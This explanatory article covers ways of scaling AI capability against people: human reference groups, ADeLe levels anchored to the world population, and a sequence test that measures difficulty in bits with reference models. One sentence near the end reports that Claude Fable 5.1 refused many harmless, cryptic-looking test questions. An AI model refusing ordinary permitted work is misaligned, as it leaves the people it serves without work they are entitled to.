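The results for scientific knowledge are odd too. Models since 2023 ranked above every human group, although the March version had domain experts ahead until 2025. On GPQA Diamond, the best model of 2023 scored 38.8%, less than half the experts' score. The models' high ranking probably comes from a different test, WMDP Chemistry, on which people with PhDs in chemistry scored only 43.3%. Models do well on tests of facts from across a whole field, and such tests can put a human marker far below where other science tests would.

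### Levels for the world's population

All these markers depend on who happened to take a test. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes using everyone alive as the reference population instead.

The starting point is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a set of 18 scales introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). For each scale, a language model rates how much a test question demands of one ability or kind of knowledge, such as logical reasoning, attention or natural science. The ratings go from 0 to 5 or more, and written rubrics define the levels. For most kinds of knowledge, level 1 is what people learn in primary school and level 5 requires graduate study. A system's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right, so testing another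 model doesn't change the scores of the others. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore calls these "absolute demand scales".

Absolute ratings can still have unequal steps. Nothing in the rubrics guarantees that going from level 3 to level 4 in logic is as big a step as going from 3 to 4 in chemistry. Romero and colleagues try to give the steps a common meaning with the formula

$$L = -\log_B(p),$$

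where $p$ is the share of the world's population that would answer a question correctly and $B$ is the factor by which that share falls with each level. If $B$ is 10, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, one that 1% can answer is at level 2, and one that 0.1% can answer is at level 3.

Romero and colleagues describe the steps as equal changes in the odds of success, but this is approximately true only for hard questions. A drop in the success rate from 1% to 0.1% divides the odds by about 10, while a drop from 80% to 8% divides them by 46.

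Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of the world, so $p$ has to come from other data. Romero and colleagues used questions from five sources:

- PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds
- TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test for younger pupils
- ICAR, a public set of reasoning puzzles
- UK Biobank, a health study that gave a short reasoning test to British adults
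- ReliabilityBench, 401 questions answered by 189 people in the US and the UK

They then asked language models to extrapolate. On one PISA question, 19% of pupils could work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. The language model receives the question, a description of the pupils and the 19% figure, and estimates what share of people worldwide would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and illness. An estimate of 8% would put the question at level 1.1 in base 10.

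To check the method, Romero and colleagues gave five language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as the younger participants or one country's pupils, and asked the models for the rate in the whole sample, which the researchers already knew.

| Test | Average error, in percentage points | Correlation with the true rates |
|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3 to 4 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| PISA | 9 to 11 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
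| TIMSS | 12 to 16 | 0.53 to 0.71 |

The language models clearly helped on ICAR, where using the subgroup's own rate as the estimate gave a larger average error, 7 points. They didn't help on TIMSS, where the subgroup's rate was off by 13 points and had a correlation of 0.83 with the true rate, higher than any of the language models achieved. That figure is an average over countries, so the comparison is rough. The language models did best on a group of mostly Western and English-speaking countries, with a correlation of 0.59. Their correlation was only 0.02 on a second group that included Egypt, Indonesia, Singapore and South Korea. Romero and colleagues take this as a sign that the method fails predictably as cultural distance grows, which is a serious problem for a scale meant to represent the whole world.

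The step from a sample to the world is also much larger than the step from a subgroup to its own sample, and nobody knows the right answer. The language models' estimates vary widely. On the UK Biobank questions, DeepSeek's estimates for the world differed from the sample's results by an average of 18 percentage points, and Grok's by 41. If 60% of the sample got a question right, a drop of 18 points would put the question at level 0.38 in base 10, and a drop of 41 points would put it at level 0.72.

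Errors of a few percentage points matter most for hard questions. If one person in a thousand can answer a question, it belongs at level 3, but overestimating that share by one percentage point would put the question just below level 2.

Romero and colleagues used these estimates to check the original rule of thumb that each ADeLe level means a tenth as many people as the level below. The values of $B$ they found vary enormously.

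| Scale | $B$ | Five levels divide the share of people who succeed by |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes) | 32 | 33 million |
| Attention | 17 | 1.5 million |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 3,400 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | 16 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 3 |

Taken literally, these bases mean that going up one level in knowledge is more progress, measured in people overtaken, than going up five levels in spatial reasoning. After this correction, Romero and colleagues find that current AI is further ahead of people in knowledge than in the other skills. The exact bases are not very reliable, because each comes from a line through at most five points. A low $B$ might mean that the levels are close together, or only that the ratings miss what makes a question hard for people.

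People are a useful reference because policymakers and the public have a sense of what people can do, and they need comparisons with people to judge which jobs AI could automate and what risks it brings. The usual alternative is a scale estimated from the results of AI models, but the set of models changes very quickly. Romero and colleagues compare their approach to taking the average human foot as a unit of length and then using it to measure other things. They concede that the world population is an awkward reference group because it includes babies and people with cognitive decline, which makes "human level" on this scale easier to reach than the level of healthy, educated adults.

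The comparison works only once the unit is fixed, as the foot is. Until then, correcting the human data changes the unit as well as the human reference points. Suppose a model gains one ADeLe level in knowledge each year. With a $B$ of 5.1, that is 0.71 tenfold steps a year. If better human data raised $B$ to 10, the same gain would be one full step a year, and AI would seem to progress about 40% faster.

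### Difficulty in bits

A scale based on shares of the population also has an upper limit. With a base of 10, the limit is about level 9.9, for a question that only one person in the world could answer. A question that nobody could answer has no level. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) tries to measure difficulty without any human results. He is also one of Romero's co-authors, so the two projects are less opposed than they look.

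His test, C-test ONE, asks for the next five terms of a sequence. The difficulty of a question is the amount of help that a small AI model, the reference model, needs to continue the sequence, plus an allowance for how long it has to think:

$$K = \min_q \left\{ -\log_2 P(q \mid x) + \log_2 T \right\}.$$

Here $x$ is the visible part of the sequence, and $q$ is a hint in words that leads the reference model to the right continuation. $P(q \mid x)$ is the probability the reference model assigns to that hint given $x$, and $T$ is the number of tokens (word fragments) it then uses. The less probable the hint, the more bits it adds. The formula adapts a measure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, in which each extra bit doubles the length of the search for a solution.

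One sequence mixes restaurant stars, tastes and weekdays: 1 star, sweet, Monday, 2 stars, sour, Tuesday and so on. It shows four tastes, and the next term is the fifth, umami. Without a hint, the reference model Qwen3-14B went back to "sweet". The hint "basic tastes" made no difference, but "5 basic tastes" led it to the right answer. That hint counted for 31.6 bits, and the 1,184 tokens added 10.2, for a total of 41.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly in all three attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in none.

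A fast Google model wrote 151 sequences. Hernández-Orallo kept those that the Google model could reliably reproduce from their rules, that had no equally simple rival rule, and that the reference model could continue with some hint. The sequence a, b, b, c, c would fail because two equally simple rules fit it. The next letter is c if each letter appears one more time than the last, but d if every letter after a appears twice. With Qwen3-14B as the reference model, 51 of the 151 sequences passed.

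Twelve models took the test:

- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5 nano
- Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5
- Google's Gemini Flash (versions 3.6 and 3.8) and Gemini Flash-Lite (versions 3.1 and 3.5)
- two small open models, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B

Models succeeded less often on harder questions, with a rank correlation of −0.79 between difficulty in bits and success (95% interval −0.87 to −0.67). A model's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. For the ten models that also have an ECI score, the rank correlation between ability and ECI score was +0.76.

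These results are good evidence that the test measures something real, but weaker evidence that bits are the best way to measure it. The length in characters of the rule that generated a sequence also correlated with success, at −0.68, as did the number of bits in the hint without the thinking time, at −0.78. The comparison with the ECI also covers only ten models. One of them, Claude Fable 5.1, refused so many of the cryptic-looking questions that another model supplied roughly two fifths of its replies.

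The test's main advantage is at the high end of difficulty, because Hernández-Orallo can assign a difficulty to a question before any frontier model has solved it. The hardest question has a difficulty of 380 bits, while GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate falls below a third at about 190 bits. Only ten questions are above that level, and Sol solved two of them in most of its attempts.

### How much depends on the reference model

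Hernández-Orallo repeated the analysis with two other reference models. The correlation between difficulty and success was −0.72 with Phi-4-reasoning and −0.53 with the weaker Qwen3-8B. Abilities measured with Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those measured with Qwen3-14B, because the weaker model needs more help with the same questions. The order of the twelve models stayed nearly the same, so for comparing models, changing the reference model is mostly a change of unit.

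For single questions, the measured difficulty can depend heavily on the reference model. The question about tastes measures 41.8 bits with Qwen3-14B and 74.9 with Qwen3-8B, and Phi-4-reasoning could not continue it with any of the hints tried. Another question measures 12 bits with Qwen3-14B and 103 with Phi-4-reasoning. A question's difficulty in bits therefore means little without the name of the reference model.

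This scale also depends on people, because the reference models learned from human writing and a hint counts as small if it resembles what people write. Hernández-Orallo intends this, as it makes the measure meaningful to humans, and notes that the questions are in English and lean towards Western culture.

### Are bits equal steps?

Hernández-Orallo argues that bits are suitable for measuring the pace of AI progress because they form a ratio scale, with a true zero and equal units. The argument is sound for the difficulty of questions, once one has chosen a reference model. Ten more bits make the required search 1,024 times as long, whether difficulty rises from 100 to 110 bits or from 150 to 160. But models don't solve sequences by searching blindly through every hint, so ten more bits need not be the same gain in capability at both levels.

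The test's results suggest that they are not. The last columns of the table below show how much harder the questions must get for a model's success rate to fall from two thirds to one third, which divides its odds of success by four.

| Model | Ability in bits | Extra bits that divide the odds by four | As a share of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 36 | 41% |
| GPT-5 nano | 110 | 43 | 39% |
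| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 140 | 55 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 160 | 61 | 38% |

Under the Rasch model, the third column would be the same for every model. Instead, it grows with ability, while the last column barely changes, staying between 35% and 46% for all ten of the larger models. Equal ratios of bits therefore seem to match equal steps in log-odds better than equal increases in bits do. If so, going from 80 bits to 160 is the same gain as going from 40 to 80, and a model family that gained 20 bits every year would be slowing down. The evidence is thin, because there are only 51 questions and because the fitted curves start close to 100% success at zero bits, which by itself pushes the numbers towards this pattern.

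Comparing bits with the ECI doesn't settle the matter. The ten models range from about 77 to 160 bits, and individual models lie up to 26 bits from the best-fitting straight line, so a gentle curve would fit about as well. Hernández-Orallo suggests checking whether ability in bits rises steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used for training and answering. If it did, each extra bit would require the same proportional increase in computing power, but researchers would still have to show that each bit adds the same amount of capability.
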